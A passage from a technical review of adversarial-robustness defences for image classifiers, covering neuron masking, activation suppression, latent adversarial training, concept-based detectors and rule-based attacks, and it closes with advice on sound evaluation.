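| 10 random units | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 sensitive concept units | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |

Masking the concept units raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 21 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points. Masking random units did not help. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the gain isn't due to chance.

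But the attack was weak. The masked network's accuracy was still falling between 50 and 100 steps, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. Even the unmasked network kept 15.7% accuracy after 100 steps, whereas in Ganeshan and colleagues' tests, five steps of PGD fooled a ResNet-152 almost every time.

It also matters which network the attack ran on. *AuxBlocks* (2019) distinguishes a static adversary, who makes adversarial images on the undefended model, from an adaptive one, who uses the defended model. Xu and colleagues don't say which kind they used. If PGD ran on the unmasked network, it optimised its images partly to exploit ten units that the defence then removed. An attacker who knew about the mask would have exploited the other 2,038 units from the start. Random masking can't settle the question, because removing ten random units out of 2,048 should make little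 difference to either kind of attack.

The experiment also doesn't show that matching a concept matters, because the masked units were both sensitive and interpretable, while the random ones were mostly neither. Masking the ten most sensitive units that match no concept would separate the effects of the two properties.

### Why surviving PGD is weak evidence

A defence can survive PGD by making adversarial images harder to find, without removing any of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens. A step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, can leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness in the network can make the gradient different on every run. In a very deep calculation, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference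 and found that seven relied on such effects. Using attacks designed to get around these effects, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

Two defences that act on activations failed against stronger attacks. One keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and the other drops activations at random. Bai, Zeng and colleagues retested both on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (2021). The first kept 50.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 16.7% when the attack averaged its gradients. The second fell from 46.4% to 20.0% under an attack that averages over the randomness.

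### Channel-wise activation suppressing

Bai and colleagues were testing their own defence, *channel-wise activation suppressing* (CAS), which turns down units that contribute little to the class. They had noticed that adversarial images activate a layer's units more evenly than ordinary images do, including these unimportant units. Adversarial training weakened these activations but left some of the unimportant units active.

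It adds a small auxiliary classifier to a hidden layer. This classifier reads the average activation of each unit $k$ and learns a weight $M_{k,c}$ for each unit and class $c$. The network then multiplies every activation by the unit's weight for one class:

$$\tilde{a}_k = M_{k,\hat{y}}\, a_k$$

During training, $\hat{y}$ is the true class. Afterwards it is whichever class the auxiliary classifier predicts.

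On CIFAR-10, adding CAS to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised accuracy from 46.5% to 48.9% under 20 steps of PGD and from 49.0% to 53.3% under an attack with the C&W loss. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 84.3% to 86.8%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy under the C&W loss rose much further, from 50.9% to 67.2%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a wider gap between the scores of different classes.

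That last figure may be unreliable, because a single gradient step lowered the same network's accuracy to 65.2%, further than the repeated C&W attack did. A repeated attack with the same budget can reach any image that a single step can, so if it lowers accuracy less, its search has probably failed.

CAS also gives an attacker a new target, the auxiliary classifier, and fooling it can make the defence itself suppress concepts that support the correct class. Suppose the auxiliary classifier gives "ski resort" weights of 1.0 for snow and 0.1 for bed, and "bedroom" weights of 0.1 and 1.0. An attack on a ski resort image has moved snow to 0.60 and bed to 0.65. The auxiliary score is then 0.665 for "ski resort" and 0.71 for "bedroom", so the network applies the bedroom weights. Snow drops to 0.06 and bed stays at 0.65. Without CAS, snow would have stayed at 0.60, nearly equal to bed.

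Bai and colleagues included the auxiliary classifier in their attack, but with a fixed weight relative to the final label. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) let the attacker choose among seven weights, including one that made the attack ignore the final label and target only the auxiliary classifier. Against this attack, with 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 43.2% with CAS and 44.7% with adversarial training alone. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it was 43.8% with CAS and 45.8% without. Yan and colleagues found that CAS helped against most of the weights but failed when the attack ignored the final label.

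Bai and colleagues had also tried the two averaging attacks on CAS, which was no less accurate under them than under ordinary PGD. But those attacks exploit weaknesses that CAS doesn't have. An adaptive attack has to target the defence being tested, so this result is only weak evidence that CAS is robust.

### What stronger attacks left of the gains

Yan and colleagues proposed a replacement, CIFS, which uses the two highest-scoring classes instead of one to choose which units to keep. If an attack pushes the true class into second place, the network can still keep the units that support it. In their tests, a version that used only the top class had 47.2% accuracy when the attacker targeted the added classifiers alone, and the best combined attack lowered it no further. With two classes, accuracy was 55.0% under the first attack and 51.2% under the second. Under 100 steps of PGD, the two-class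 version raised accuracy from 44.7% to 48.7%.

A later comparison used *AutoAttack*, a standard set of four attacks. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists them: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a search that uses no gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing against AutoAttack an unwritten rule for new defences. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, applied it to CAS, CIFS and their own method, A3. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

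| Added to adversarial training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS each appeared to help under PGD but made the network slightly worse under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the comparison with two networks, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, adding either method gave lower accuracy under AutoAttack than adversarial training alone. CAS lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Such consistent drops are hard to explain by poor tuning, though researchers may tune rivals' methods less carefully than their own.

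A3, which scales activations down by amounts learned during training, did better, though its gain also shrank, from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching off the scaling in the trained network lowered accuracy from 58.66% to 51.56% under PGD, but only from 47.28% to 46.72% under AutoAttack. This suggests that the scaling itself mostly hinders PGD's search, and that most of the gain that remains under AutoAttack comes from the training. Zeroing the units that A3 scales, as in neuron masking, gave 46.55% under AutoAttack, slightly worse than leaving them unscaled.

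### Training against changes to the activations

*Latent adversarial training* leaves every unit in place and trains the later layers to tolerate changes to them. Write the network as $h(g(x))$, where $g$ computes the activations of a chosen layer and $h$ turns them into class scores. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the worst change to the pixels. The latent version looks for the worst change $d$ to the activations:

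$$\min_{g,\,h} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|d\| \le r} L\left(h(g(x)+d),\, y\right)\right]$$

For a photograph of a ski resort, the most harmful change would lower the activation for snow and raise it for bed, and training would adjust the network until it still classified the photograph correctly despite that change. Nobody has to name the concepts first, because the search for the most harmful change finds whichever directions do the most damage.

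Kumari and colleagues found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain easy to disturb, then trained such networks further with latent adversarial training. They reported higher accuracy under PGD attacks on several image datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Later research has also applied the method to language models and to flaws that the training examples don't reveal, such as planted backdoors.

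A network can become more robust to edits of its activations without becoming more robust to changes in the image. Suppose no change to the layer's activations shorter than $r$ alters the label, and the attacker's pixel budget can move the activations by at most $R$. The classifier is safe if $R$ is smaller than $r$. In the example with three hidden units, the shortest change that makes the scores tie has length 0.73, so a pixel budget that moves the activations by at most 0.5 cannot change the label. Latent adversarial training raises $r$, but its objective doesn't limit $R$. As Goodfellow and colleagues observed, the network can meet the objective by making all its activations larger, and then $R$ grows along with $r$.

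SPECTRA has the same gap, but Robust Concept Learning does not, because it trains on altered pixels. Kumari and colleagues reduced the problem by starting from networks already trained on adversarial images. The finished network still needs to be tested with an attack on its input pixels, because only that test will show whether some of the latent training went toward activations that no image can produce.

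### Detectors that watch concepts

A defender can also try to detect attacks instead of making the classifier resist them. The attack on the lemon image changed the sphere probe's output mainly in the last layer, so a detector could flag an image whenever probes on early and late layers disagree.

Such a detector may work well on ordinary PGD images, because ordinary PGD has no reason to keep the probes in agreement. As with a monitor of sparse features, an attacker who knows about the detector can add it to the objective. If $D$ is the detector's score and it raises an alarm above $\tau$, the attack becomes

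$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; D(x+\delta) - \tau\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily an alarm counts against the attack. The penalty disappears once the score is below the threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to make the image look perfectly normal to the detector.

Attacks of this kind have already succeeded against concept lists. A detector that checked only which concepts were present would have missed every successful use of Opsahl and Antun's concept-preserving attack. Feature mimicry copies the activations of one deep layer from a real photograph, so it could evade a detector that checks whether that layer looks natural.

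Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about the heat maps known as class activation maps. Earlier work had shown that an attack can leave the map for the predicted class intact. Xu and colleagues argue that an attack is harder to hide if a defender examines the maps for both the true and the target class, because their adversarial images changed both. But they made those images with attacks that weren't designed to hide anything, and they didn't test whether an attack could keep both maps intact.

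An extra constraint can weaken an attack. Peng and colleagues' attack on concepts lost most of its effect when it had to keep the label unchanged. A detector might therefore force an attacker to use a larger budget, even if it can't stop the attack. An experimenter could measure this by fixing the rate of false alarms and counting the images that receive a wrong label and escape detection. False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about one alarm in 54 is real.

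### Attacking a rule about concepts

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attack the connection between concepts and labels. Their *concept-based property attack* tries to make a classifier break a rule such as

$$\text{red} \wedge \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The rule fails if the network represents the sign as red and octagonal but gives it another label.

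An ordinary classifier has no output for "red", so researchers attached linear probes to its hidden layers to detect such concepts. On real roads, octagons and the word "STOP" occur together, so a probe trained on photographs might learn to detect one from the other. For traffic signs, the researchers therefore trained the probes on generated pictures that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

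PGD needs an objective with a gradient, and a rule that is either true or false doesn't have one. *Fuzzy logic* solves this by giving every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In the version used for the image experiments, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" is 1 minus the value of A. "A implies B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the rule has the value

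$$T = \max\left(1 - \min(\text{red}, \text{octagonal}),\; \text{stop sign}\right)$$

and the attack changes the pixels to lower $T$.

Suppose a photograph of a stop sign scores 0.95 for red, 0.90 for octagonal and 0.97 for "stop sign". Then $T$ is the larger of $1 - 0.90 = 0.10$ and 0.97. Only the larger term affects $T$, so the attack starts by lowering the stop-sign score, as an output attack would. It starts raising the octagon score only when the stop-sign score falls below 0.10. The attack is different on a photograph of a round speed-limit sign. If octagonal scores 0.05 and "stop sign" 0.01, $T$ is 0.95, and the attack has to make the network detect an octagon that isn't there, though the label can stay correct throughout.

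The reverse rule, "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", allows a third outcome, in which the network keeps the label "stop sign" but the octagon probe stops responding. This would be a failed output attack, because the label hasn't changed.

### Output attacks as a special case

Dankworth and colleagues prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of theirs. Replacing "red and octagonal" with a condition that is always true makes the first term of $T$ zero, so $T$ equals the stop-sign score, and lowering it is an untargeted output attack. If the rule's conclusion is also changed to "not a speed-limit sign", $T$ is 1 minus the speed-limit score, and lowering it is a targeted attack.

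Adding conditions to a rule provably never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a success. An output attack on a stop sign succeeds if the network gives it any wrong label, while the rule attack also requires the network to detect red and an octagon. But an attacker with a list of rules needs to break only one, so a longer list gives more ways to succeed. A smaller set of successful outputs also doesn't by itself make the altered images more meaningful or more useful for training.

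That last claim began as a hypothesis in an earlier paper, also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, where Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) suggested that rule-breaking images would be especially informative for retraining. The 2026 experiments test this on handwritten digits and traffic signs. In a biased version of the traffic-sign data, each picture has a small square on its left side, in a different colour for each class, so a network can learn the colour and ignore the sign.

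Dankworth and colleagues retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, made either with PGD on the label or with the rule attack. As a control, they reversed the rule attack so that it raised compliance with the rules. The figures are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false positives into one number with a maximum of 1:

| Network and data | Tested on | No retraining | PGD | Rule-breaking | Control |
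|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, biased signs | Unattacked images | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-8, biased signs | Unattacked images | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16, biased signs | Unattacked images | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary signs | PGD images | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| M3, ordinary signs | PGD images | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
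| LeNet-5, ordinary signs | PGD images | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

Rule-based retraining did best on the biased data by a small margin. The transformer gained 0.807 from it and 0.793 from the control, so about 98% of the improvement didn't depend on breaking the rules. The transformer's advantage over PGD retraining, 0.013, is larger than the usual variation between its five training runs, but the advantages for ResNet-8 and VGG-16 are not. No network was trained further on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much of the recovery required any attack.

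PGD retraining scored higher on PGD images (0.866 against 0.689 for the transformer), but it had the advantage of training on the kind of attack used in the test.

### Does it matter which way the attack pushes the concepts?

If retraining works because of what the rules mean, retraining on an attack that raises compliance with the rules should protect a network less than retraining on one that breaks them. The compliance-raising attack, used as a control, matched or beat the rule-breaking attack on PGD images in five of the 15 combinations of network and dataset.

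The control's success at changing labels may explain this. It was meant to reverse the effect on the rules, but it also fooled the classifiers. On ordinary traffic signs, it changed the label of 91.3% of images for M3, compared with 76.7% for the rule-breaking attack. In all five cases where the control protected a network at least as well as the rule-breaking attack did, it had changed more labels, by 7 to 18 percentage points. Protection may therefore depend on how often the training images fool the network, regardless of how they affect the concepts.

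The original claim may still hold in the remaining cases. ResNet-8, VGG-16 and the vision transformer mislabeled nearly all traffic signs under both attacks, so the two attacks are better matched there. Rule-breaking protected these networks better each time, by 0.01 to 0.09. But the scores varied by similar amounts between training runs, so this suggests but doesn't prove that direction matters.

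The inaccuracy of the symbol probes weakens the claim further. Six of the eight traffic-sign rules involve a symbol, such as the word "STOP" or the number 50. In the transformer trained on ordinary signs, the colour and shape probes were almost perfect, but the symbol probes had an average F1 of only 0.22. An attack on such a probe may change its output without changing anything the network uses to represent the symbol.

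Compliance with the rules is also a poor guide. Before retraining, the transformer trained on biased signs satisfied the rules 87% of the time, although its F1 for the signs themselves was 0.132. A rule holds automatically when its conditions aren't met, so a network that detects no octagons never breaks the rule about octagons. For this reason, Dankworth and colleagues don't use compliance as their main measure.

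The protection itself is uncertain for two reasons. The attack budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times the usual 8/255 for small colour photographs. It could turn a dull red pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 into a greyish one at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, removing the colour as well as the network's response to it. Dankworth and colleagues also don't state that they made new PGD images against each retrained network. An F1 above 0.9 under such a large budget is easier to explain if the images were made against the original network, in which case the test measures resistance to attacks transferred from another network.

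The method was also tested on a language model that looks for security flaws in computer code. F1 on unattacked code was 0.569 before retraining, 0.587 after rule-based retraining and 0.423 after standard adversarial retraining. These scores suggest that rule-based retraining is less likely to harm ordinary performance, but they don't measure robustness.

### What a sound evaluation would include

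A sound test of neuron masking would first attack the masked network, with the mask in place at every gradient step. The attack should start from several random points and run until more steps no longer lower accuracy. If a defence adds a classifier, a probe or a detector, the attacker should be free to target that part alone, the final label alone or any mixture of the two, and to choose a different mixture for each image. AutoAttack is a useful minimum, but its attacks use only the final scores and may miss a weakness in an added part.

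A few checks that need little compute can reveal that a search for adversarial images has failed. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy at least as much as an attack with one step, and accuracy should approach zero as the allowed perturbation grows very large. A search without gradients should seldom find adversarial images that gradient attacks miss. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, such a search found none, which is evidence that the gradients of those models were usable.

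These checks show whether the classifier is more robust, but not whether protecting concepts made it so. To test that, the experimenter needs a second network with the same number of protected units. Those units should be as sensitive to attack as the concept units and affect the class scores as much, but match no concept. In a retraining experiment, the control images should fool the original network as often as the concept-based ones do, and another network should train for equally long on clean images. The experimenter should then attack each network with new attacks made against it, at the same pixel budget, and also report its accuracy on clean images. If the network with protected concept units still does better, the concepts have contributed something that sensitivity and extra training can't explain.
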